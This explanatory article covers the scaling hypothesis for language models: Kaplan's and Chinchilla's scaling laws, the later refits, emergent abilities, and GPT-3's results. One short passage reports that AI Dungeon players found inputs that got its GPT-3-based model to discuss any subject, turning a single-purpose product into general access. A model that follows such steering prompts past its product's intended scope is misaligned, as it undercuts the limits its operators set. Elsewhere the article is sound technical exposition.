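# The scaling hypothesis and the disagreement over how fast to commercialise large language models

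## What does the scaling hypothesis claim?

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that a simple, general learning method will keep producing more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems as developers use more computation and data. Most of the argument about it concerns large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products. Researchers who accept the hypothesis expect progress to come mainly from larger training runs. Those runs are expensive, and since 2019 people who agree about scaling have disagreed about how soon to release the resulting models and how soon to sell them.

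### How developers train a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained the models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) on web text that averaged 1.4 tokens per word. To write, a model picks a probable token, adds it to the text and repeats.

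The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called parameters or weights, and the model's size is the number of parameters it has. The parameters start out random. During training, the model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nobody programs rules of grammar or facts about the world into the model. Most current language models use a network design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the earlier words that matter most to the prediction.

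Loss is the average error of these predictions, and lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. A model that treated all 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary as equally likely would have a loss of about 10.8. No model can reach zero, because human writing is not perfectly predictable.

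Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that training takes six operations per parameter for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Doubling either the model's size or the amount of text therefore doubles the compute. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. By their formula, one pass of their largest model (1.5 billion parameters) over their largest dataset (23 billion tokens) takes about 2.4 petaflop/s-days. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, the largest training runs have now probably passed 10^26 operations, which is more than a million petaflop/s-days.

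Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, is the largest and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in smaller stages, often by reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's outputs and make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores come from human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. The parameters stay fixed once training ends, but a model can still pick up a new task from the prompt. Given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a good model supplies the fourth translation. This ability, called few-shot learning, impressed supporters of scaling because nobody had trained the model for the particular task.

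### Three claims under one name

The phrase "scaling hypothesis" covers at least three claims, and people often switch between them. The weakest is that loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute. A stronger claim is that useful abilities arise as the loss falls. The strongest is that, given a reasonable network design, scale is nearly all that is needed for general intelligence, the ability to handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can.

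The evidence that loss falls predictably is good. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed smooth curves, with no sign of a bend at the upper end. The returns diminish, since doubling the parameters cut the loss by only about 5%. The researchers conceded that they had no solid theory of why the curves hold, which makes it hard to know when to trust them. The claim is an extrapolation outside the measured range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

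It is harder to establish whether abilities improve as the loss falls, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy. Kaplan and colleagues left the question open, comparing the loss to economic growth, where the particular inventions behind the smooth total can't be seen. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, whether anyone could predict the loss at which a given ability would appear (*Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*). Amodei replied that researchers could sometimes predict the loss to several significant figures, but that predicting specific abilities was more like predicting the weather on one particular day. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly partly because answers are marked only as right or wrong. In addition, for example, the probability that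 a model gives to the correct sum may climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model starts getting sums right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that researchers still cannot reliably say when a particular capability will appear, and that they disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

Amodei also told Patel that he did not expect scale to determine what a model should value, because learning to predict text teaches a model what tends to follow what, which leaves that question open.

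Someone could accept the measured loss curve and still deny that scale is nearly enough for general intelligence. The curve might flatten beyond the measured range, developers might run out of text, or the loss might keep falling without models gaining the missing abilities. When Patel asked Amodei how he would explain a plateau, Amodei suggested a problem with the training objective. The tokens that matter for a skill such as expert programming may be so rare that common, superficial ones swamp them. He thought this unlikely, but a smooth curve doesn't rule it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both a stall and systems that match or surpass people across cognitive work as plausible outcomes for 2030.

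### Sutton's essay and Amodei's memo

The hypothesis draws on an older argument about how AI research makes progress. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) reviews seventy years of the field and concludes that general methods that can use ever more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods displaced systems that used knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and neural networks later did better still. Computer vision researchers abandoned hand-designed methods for finding edges and shapes.

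Sutton's explanation is economic. The price of computation falls exponentially, but researchers design their methods as though the amount available were fixed. Building human knowledge into a method helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher, but it later limits progress.

Sutton's lesson is a judgement about which kinds of method win over decades. He offered no equation, did not mention language models and chose cases in which computation had won. He also left room for invention, since somebody has to find the learning methods that scale. A reader can therefore accept the lesson and still doubt that next-token prediction is the right thing to scale up, as Sutton himself appears to. Patel paraphrased his objection in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), warning that Sutton might not put it that way. On this view, a system with the true core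 of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and compute, plus purpose-built practice environments, to learn how to use a spreadsheet.

Amodei agreed it was puzzling that models train on trillions of tokens when no human sees trillions of words, but he guessed that this would not matter. He suggested that pretraining lies somewhere between human learning and human evolution, because a network starts from random numbers, whereas evolution has already given the brain much of its structure.

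Earlier in the same conversation, when Patel asked what the scaling hypothesis now amounted to, Amodei had gone back to a memo that he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He considers it basically the same idea as Sutton's. Clever new techniques matter little, the memo held, and only a few things count. He recalled seven:

- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
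- the length of training
- an objective that keeps rewarding improvement at any scale
- two related items, normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable.

Amodei was recalling a memo nearly nine years old ("I think I listed seven of them"). He placed it just after GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT language models, but *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern Branwen, 2020) dates GPT-1 to about 2018, which is too late for a memo of that age. He told Patel that when he first saw language models scale in 2019, he gave the idea roughly even odds, which he thought was far more than anyone else did. By February 2026 he gave a 90% chance that AI would reach what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. The later figure deserves more scrutiny than the earlier one because he now runs a company that sells such models.

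Amodei's list includes the breadth of the training data as well as scale. He recalled that GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text and did not generalise well to other kinds of writing. That changed when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad collection of web pages. Given a list of house sizes and prices, the model would continue the pattern, performing a crude linear regression even though it had never seen the task in that form.

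Amodei's list also includes next-token prediction as only one of several suitable objectives, so he counts recent progress in reinforcement learning as part of the same hypothesis. He said that performance on mathematics contests and many other tasks rises steadily with the logarithm of training time, though Patel had pointed out that no scaling law for reinforcement learning is publicly known. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from model size alone. This fits poorly with the expectation that ever larger pretraining runs would produce all the improvement. It is consistent with Amodei's broader version of the hypothesis, which is harder to refute because it allows for more sources of improvement.

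### Gwern's argument from prediction

Gwern's essay, written after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, defends the boldest claim, the strong scaling hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, once researchers have a network design that they can enlarge and apply uniformly, they can simply train bigger and bigger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. The essay contrasts this with the weak scaling hypothesis, according to which the parts of an intelligent system will also be large and expensive, but researchers must first invent the right algorithm for each part, much as if they were rebuilding a mammal's brain module by module. A laboratory that believes the strong version should put its money into one enormous training run, while one that believes the weak version should spread its money over many research projects and use compute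 to search for algorithms.

Gwern used the distinction to explain how the laboratories of 2020 behaved. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and it was betting on the strong version as a startup would. DeepMind, which had long-term funding from Google, held the weak version and drew heavily on neuroscience. Google Brain, a Google AI research group, preferred work that might reach a product such as Google Translate. Anthropic, which now makes the Claude models, did not yet exist. Gwern was interpreting the laboratories' beliefs as an outsider.

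The strong version of the hypothesis requires an explanation of why predicting text should produce intelligence. Gwern argues that human writing depends on logic, causes, physical facts and other people's beliefs, so a model cannot predict it very well without capturing those things. Gwern's essay follows a model through training and measures its error in bits per character, which is the loss calculated with base-2 logarithms per character instead of per token.

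| What the model has picked up | Error, in bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing: every character equally likely | 8 |
| How often letters and spaces occur | about 5 |
| Which words exist, punctuation, plurals | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to appear near each other | just under 3 |
| Word order, so that sentences start to make sense | about 2 |
| Passages that sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
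| Human readers doing the same task | about 0.7 |

The figures are illustrative; Gwern based them on watching small networks that predicted one character at a time. The early gains are large and easy, because letter frequencies show up in every line of text, but the later ones are tiny. In a sentence where Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things, a model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" does worse than one that always gets the pronoun right by less than 0.02 bits per character on average. Remembering ten sentences later that a character has died reduces the average error by far less than that, though any reader would notice the mistake at once. Gwern concluded that the remaining gap between a model and a human reader is numerically small but consists largely of reasoning and common sense. Amodei made the same argument to Patel in 2023 with a test from child psychology.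 If Mary leaves an object in a room and Chuck removes it while she is away, a model has to keep track of what Mary believes to continue the story correctly.

However, the argument shows at most that a model with human-level loss would have to do much of what people do when they understand a text, not that training will ever produce such a model. Gwern raised this objection too, and had long found the reasoning irrefutable but unconvincing, rather like a proof that some universal algorithm would solve AI on a computer bigger than the universe. Training might need more text than exists. Models might be too small to get past surface patterns, or might absorb facts without ever learning to reason.

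GPT-3 persuaded Gwern where the argument alone had not, because its loss stayed on the predicted curve and it could learn tasks from a few examples. In a footnote, Gwern estimated that matching human prediction would still take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, but called the extrapolation irresponsible. Gwern did not know which abilities the next drop in loss would bring, and knew of nobody who did.

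### Training, releasing and selling

Training produces only a model's parameters, so a laboratory that accepts any of these arguments still has to decide what to do with them. It can release the model by publishing the parameters for anyone to download, or by keeping them on its own computers and letting people send requests through an application programming interface (API). It can sell the model by charging for access or by building a product around it, as OpenAI did when it combined several models with a chat interface to make ChatGPT.

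A laboratory can make these choices separately. It can train a model and use it only internally, give the parameters away and earn nothing, or charge for an API and keep the parameters private. Releasing the parameters is harder to reverse than offering an API, because a developer can shut off an API but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

People who believe in scaling can still disagree about how soon to release a model. Someone who holds the strong version of the hypothesis may want to train the next model as fast as possible, then study it inside the laboratory for a year. A colleague who interprets the scaling curves the same way may want the public to use it within weeks. A laboratory that needs revenue to pay for its next training run may be unable to decide about training and selling separately.

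## How do scaling laws work, and what can they not predict?

A scaling law is an equation that researchers fit to the results of many small training runs and use to predict the loss of a larger run before paying for it. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published the laws that influenced the size of GPT-3.

### The experiments behind the 2020 laws

The team trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Most runs made 250,000 updates to the parameters, each using about half a million tokens (the batch size). The team also varied the batch size, the length of the passages and the shape of the network.

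A network's shape had little effect on its loss. With about the same number of parameters, a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. The type of network mattered, since long short-term memory networks, an older design that handles one token at a time, predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but the later ones less well. The models trained only on web pages, but their loss on books and Wikipedia fell at about the same rate as their loss on web text.

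Kaplan and colleagues summarised the results in three power laws, equations in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another.

| Law | When it applies | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| L = (N₀/N)^0.076 | Text is plentiful and the model trains until its loss has almost stopped falling | N₀ ≈ 8.8 × 10^13 parameters |
| L = (D₀/D)^0.095 | Text is limited, the model is large, and training stops when the loss on unseen text stops falling | D₀ ≈ 5.4 × 10^13 tokens |
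| L = (C₀/C)^0.050 | Compute is limited, text is plentiful, and the model has the best size for the budget | C₀ ≈ 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop/s-days |

L is the loss, D is the number of tokens in the dataset and C is the training compute. N is the number of parameters, excluding those that convert tokens into the numbers the network works with. The constants N₀, D₀ and C₀ depend on how the researchers split text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents matter more because they determine how fast the loss falls. On a graph where both axes go up in multiples of ten, each law is a downward-sloping straight line, and the exponent is its steepness.

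For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, N₀/N is about 58,700, and raising that to the power 0.076 gives a loss of 2.30. A model with that loss typically gives the correct token a probability of about 10%. Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, which lowers the loss to 1.93 and raises the typical probability to about 14%.

Compute has the smallest exponent. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, and a hundred times multiplies it by about 0.79. To halve the loss, a developer would need 2^20 (roughly a million) times the compute, which is why scaling soon came to depend on money.

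Each law assumes that nothing else is holding the model back. If developers enlarge a model without giving it more text, it starts to overfit, learning peculiarities of its training text that do not help with new text. The researchers found that a model eight times larger needed only about five times as much data to avoid this.

### How to divide a compute budget

Training compute, C, is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of training tokens. On a fixed budget, a developer who doubles the model's size therefore has to halve the number of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as C^0.73, which means that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on about 1.9 times as many tokens.

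They gave this advice because larger models learned more from each token. A developer would do best to train a very large model and stop while its loss was still about 10% above where it would settle. This model would need 2.7 times as many parameters as a smaller one trained to within 2% of its own final loss, but it would reach the same loss with 65% less compute.

The researchers noticed that their laws would eventually conflict. Under this advice, the amount of text grows so slowly that the data law limits the fall in loss to C^−0.03, while the compute law predicts a fall of C^−0.05. At some point the compute law therefore predicts a lower loss than is possible under the data law. They put that point at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the laws to fail there or earlier. They also guessed that the loss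 at that point, about 1.7, might be close to the minimum set by the unpredictability of human writing.

Two years later, researchers at DeepMind arrived at different advice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways. They compared the training curves of models of fixed sizes. They also fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the size with the lowest loss. Finally, they fitted one equation to all the results:

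L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor could not remove. The next term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the last is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For a fixed compute budget, the equation gives the lowest loss when a 1% increase in model size would reduce the loss by as much as a 1% increase in data. That happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, and combining this with C = 6ND shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, model size and data should both grow as the square root of compute, so with ten times the compute, the best model is 3.2 times as large and is trained on 3.2 times as much text. The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, all far below 0.73.

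The new α of 0.34 and the earlier 0.076 describe different quantities, so they do not contradict each other. The 2020 law applies to the whole loss, whereas the 2022 exponent applies only to the part above the floor E. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that researchers who leave out the floor can underestimate an exponent by a factor of more than two.

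Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in 4. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also cost less to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

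This was only one comparison at large scale. Chinchilla also used a different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. The researchers found that these changes alone improved a smaller model, so the better division of compute may not account for the whole gain. Chinchilla had also trained on more text, which raised the chance that it had seen some of the test material, so the researchers put less weight on the comparisons of loss than on MMLU and BIG-bench.

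### GPT-3's budget

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The training took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 operations, or about 3,600 petaflop/s-days.

The Chinchilla result amounts to a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with N parameters, training compute is then 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². Setting this equal to GPT-3's compute budget gives a model of about 51 billion parameters. The 2020 formula, at its recommended batch size, gives a model even larger than GPT-3.

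| Division of GPT-3's compute | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula of Kaplan and colleagues | about 310 billion | about 170 billion | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Rule of 20 tokens per parameter | about 51 billion | about 1 trillion | 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that 175 billion parameters would have been the right size for a model only if its developer had 3.7 to 4.2 trillion training tokens and 12 to 14 times the compute used to train GPT-3.

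The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers who want a model that is cheap to run often choose a smaller one and train it on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training. Every run in the 2020 experiments used the same schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, so runs that stopped early never reached the low rates that help a model settle.

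Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this explanation by rebuilding the 2020 set-up and correcting it one step at a time, measuring the exponent again after each correction. They analysed more than 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, using two collections of web text.

| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
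|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lowering the learning rate to suit each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning each model size separately, with a constant learning rate after the warm-up | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The reproduction starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 before they adjusted for batch size.

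The largest correction was to include the compute used by the last layer, which the 2020 calculation left out. This layer turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The omission excluded about 10% of the compute in the largest test model and about 90% in the smallest. Small models therefore appeared to use much less compute than they did, which distorted the slope.

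Another part of the gap came from the warm-up, the first stretch of training, when developers raise the learning rate from a very low starting value. In the 2020 experiments, the warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, and some small models reached their best stopping point before it ended. The batch size was also too large for small models, which received only a few hundred updates.

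Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, as the DeepMind team had proposed, closed little of the gap between OpenAI's 2020 exponent and the Chinchilla exponent. Porian and colleagues reached the Chinchilla exponent without it. The 2020 curves were smooth, but errors in the results for the smallest models skewed the slope of the fitted line. OpenAI then extrapolated that line to a model more than a hundred times larger than any in the study.

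### The dispute over Chinchilla's fit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed an inconsistency in the 2022 paper. Its published equation implied an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but its other two methods supported 20, the ratio DeepMind had used. The researchers, who worked at the research group Epoch AI, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 results from a published graph by measuring each dot's position and converting its colour into a loss.

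Their own fit to these results gave:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

This version implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods. The original confidence interval was also suspiciously narrow. The DeepMind team placed one exponent between 0.454 and 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs, but they probably made fewer than 500.

The DeepMind researchers confirmed the cause. Their fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points when it should have summed them, and this made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. Rounding made the published equation even less accurate, because changing β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

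The refitted equation also shows that loss changes little near the optimum. It gives a loss of 2.01 for GPT-3's actual division of compute and 1.99 for the model with 51 billion parameters, though these numbers are only illustrative because GPT-3 trained on different text. The smaller model's predicted loss is less than 1% lower, but it would need less than a third of the compute for each token it reads or writes. Another tenfold increase in compute would remove about a third of the loss above the floor, but the total would fall only from 1.99 to 1.93, a reduction of 3%, compared with 11% under the 2020 law.

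A further check supported Chinchilla's practical advice. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the 2022 paper's parameter counts were ambiguous, differing by up to 15.2% depending on the calculation, but all three plausible counts still gave about 20 tokens per parameter. When the researchers deliberately added errors, the ratio was most sensitive to those that affected small and large models unequally, much as the last-layer mistake did in 2020.

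These laws are still hard to fit reliably. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can significantly change the conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to reproduce the work. The form of the equation also matters. *Skaling* (2026) compares Chinchilla's equation with one that combines features of the 2020 and 2022 laws. In one comparison, the two equations predicted the most distant results about equally well when fitted to a full set of training runs. When they were fitted to a restricted selection of those runs, the error of Chinchilla's equation was about six times as large as the other's.

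### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

Even a perfect prediction of the loss would leave a developer uncertain about what the model could do. This is the central argument of *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). The group worked at Anthropic and included Kaplan and Dario Amodei, who had both worked on the 2020 scaling laws.

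Their examples came from models that other groups had tested. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered under 1% of three-digit additions correctly. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model got 80%. Versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, but the full model scored 60%. In a family of Google models that wrote computer programs, the share of correct programs rose from 6% to 13% when the size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters. The previous hundredfold increase in size had produced very small gains.

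Such jumps can coexist with a smooth loss because a single task, such as addition, barely moves the average.

Ganguli and colleagues concluded that predictable loss makes it less risky to invest in a large model, because the developer can calculate in advance how much general performance the money will buy. They also concluded that unpredictable abilities make it hard to judge whether the finished model is safe to deploy, since a harmful ability may be absent from every smaller model the developer has studied.

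Testing the finished model reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it, because people can type anything into a language model. The game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 adapted for fantasy role-playing. Players found inputs that got it to discuss any subject, which gave them general access to GPT-3 through a product that seemed to have a single purpose.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

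Later in 2022, a group mainly from Google named these jumps "emergent abilities" (Wei, Tay and colleagues, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2022). They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of previously published cases in which performance stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it. The table gives some of the points at which they saw abilities appear.

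| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute, in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Solving mathematical word problems better by writing out the reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
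| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last case shows how easily people can mistake a model's failure for a limit of next-token prediction. GPT-3 did no better than chance when it had one example to work from, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that the network design or the training objective might be at fault. Google later trained PaLM with the same general design and objective, and the largest version succeeded.

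Wei and colleagues noted that better data or training methods can lower these thresholds. One group found that training a model to follow instructions helped only at around 68 billion parameters, but another soon got the same behaviour from much smaller models of a different design.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so the ability seems to appear late and suddenly. A metric that gave credit for each correct token would show steady progress.

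Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They examined six emergent tasks from BIG-bench and found that the models' loss on the correct answers was already improving at sizes where the usual scores were still near chance. But they thought all-or-nothing marking could at best partly explain the jumps, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the model only chooses among a few options.

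That reply is weaker than it looks, because a multiple-choice test also has a threshold. A model scores nothing on a question until it ranks the correct option above all the others. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews the evidence of abrupt improvements on particular tasks and discusses whether emergent abilities exist.

The objection is right that a model's score can jump without an abrupt change inside the model, but it helps less when someone needs a forecast. Customers need the whole answer to be right, since a sum with four correct digits out of five is no use to them. A forecaster could try to extrapolate the smooth measure and calculate the score from it, but for long answers a small error in the extrapolation becomes a large error in the score. If an answer takes 50 correct tokens in a row, a probability of 0.95 per token gives a success rate of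 8%, while 0.97 gives 22% and 0.99 gives 61%. Forecasters also cannot plot a curve for an ability that nobody has thought to test.

All of these laws concern pretraining and do not cover the gains that developers now get from reinforcement learning.

### Why power laws arise

A common explanation for these curves is that they come from power laws in the text itself. According to Zipf's law, the second most common word in a large body of text appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. Theorists have proved that a power law in the data produces one in the loss for some kinds of model, but these models are far simpler than transformers that predict text.

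In a related theory, the loss is divided into many separate skills, which a model learns in order of usefulness. The importance of the k-th skill is assumed to be proportional to k^−(1+a). Once the model has learned n skills, the remaining loss is the combined importance of all the others, which is roughly proportional to n^−a. This would explain how the total loss can follow a smooth power law even if the model acquires each skill suddenly. Barkeshli and colleagues credit versions of this idea to Michaud and colleagues (2024) and Ren and colleagues (2025). The theory does not explain why the importance of the skills should itself follow a power law.

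Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether a model's loss can follow a power law when its training data contain none. They randomly connected 8,192 points with about 53,000 links and generated sequences by moving from point to point, picking a link at random each time. They trained small two-layer transformers to predict the next point. Neither the network of links nor the sequences contained a power law, but the loss still followed one, with an exponent of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for the amount of data. A power law fitted the results much better than an exponential curve.

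Estimating the chance of each step by counting how often it occurred would give an error that shrank in proportion to 1/D, a power law with an exponent of 1. The transformers' error fell more slowly than this baseline as the data grew.

To get closer to real language, the researchers then trained models on text generated by a series of simple language models. The simplest of these generated each word from only the one before it. The exponent for size changed steadily with the complexity of the text, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. On real text, two-layer transformers with a context of only 100 tokens reproduced several of the main published scaling results.

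These findings weaken one common argument for the bolder versions of the scaling hypothesis. A model that predicts a random walk also improves along a smooth curve, even though further scaling can only make its table of probabilities more accurate. Evidence that a model is learning to reason therefore has to come from tests of what it can do, not from a straight line on a scaling graph.

The experiments used small models and did not establish what determines the exponents for real language. A developer who knew this might be able to increase an exponent and get a larger improvement from the same compute.

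## Did GPT-3 and its successors bear the hypothesis out?

OpenAI had fitted its scaling laws to models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, announced in May 2020, had 175 billion, so it tested two of the claims known as the scaling hypothesis: that loss falls predictably with scale, and that useful abilities arise as loss falls.

### Eight models and no fine-tuning

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported on eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All eight had nearly the same design as GPT-2, and each trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of text. Differences between their scores therefore come from size and the compute that goes with it, rather than from better algorithms or data.

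The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is harder to interpret because OpenAI also changed the training text. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which records a discussion among researchers, GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text and GPT-3 on 570. For GPT-3, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, then removed duplicates and kept the pages that resembled good writing. It added books, Wikipedia and a larger version of GPT-2's web collection. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the Wikipedia text about three times over, but on less than half of the Common Crawl text.

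In 2020, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model for a task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues left GPT-3's parameters unchanged and instead described the task in the prompt, with either no examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot) or as many as would fit (few-shot). GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, which usually left room for 10 to 100 examples.

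### What improved with size

The table gives few-shot scores, in per cent, for four of the eight models. The last column shows the best previously reported result, usually from a fine-tuned model.

| Test | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: general knowledge, with nothing to look up | 7.0 | 32.1 | 57.5 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
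| LAMBADA: the last word of a passage | 22.0 | 57.0 | 81.3 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| HellaSwag: the most sensible ending to a story or set of instructions | 33.5 | 54.9 | 71.3 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| Winogrande: what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 51.3 | 59.1 | 70.0 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| SuperGLUE: average of eight language tasks | 50.2 | 60.0 | 66.9 | 73.2 | 89.0 |
| ANLI, first round: whether one sentence follows from another | 32.1 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 36.8 | 73.8 |
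| Adding two-digit numbers | 2.0 | 4.5 | 55.5 | 100 | none |
| Removing symbols inserted between the letters of a word | 0.1 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 67.2 | none |

Knowledge grew steadily with model size. On TriviaQA, each of the first two tenfold increases in size added about 25 points. Arithmetic improved little until the models were large, then improved quickly, as in the three-digit sums that Ganguli and colleagues later cited. On ANLI, where guessing gets about 33%, scores had barely started to rise even with the largest model. These results support the claim that abilities arise as the loss falls, but they also show that they do so unevenly.

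Larger models also made better use of the examples. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, but nothing in the passage indicates that only one word is missing, so the model may continue the sentence instead. Brown and colleagues rewrote the test as a series of fill-in-the-blank examples. The smallest model then scored about 20 points lower than it had zero-shot, while the largest scored 10 points higher. Few-shot learning therefore depended on scale, and OpenAI had not trained any of the models for it.

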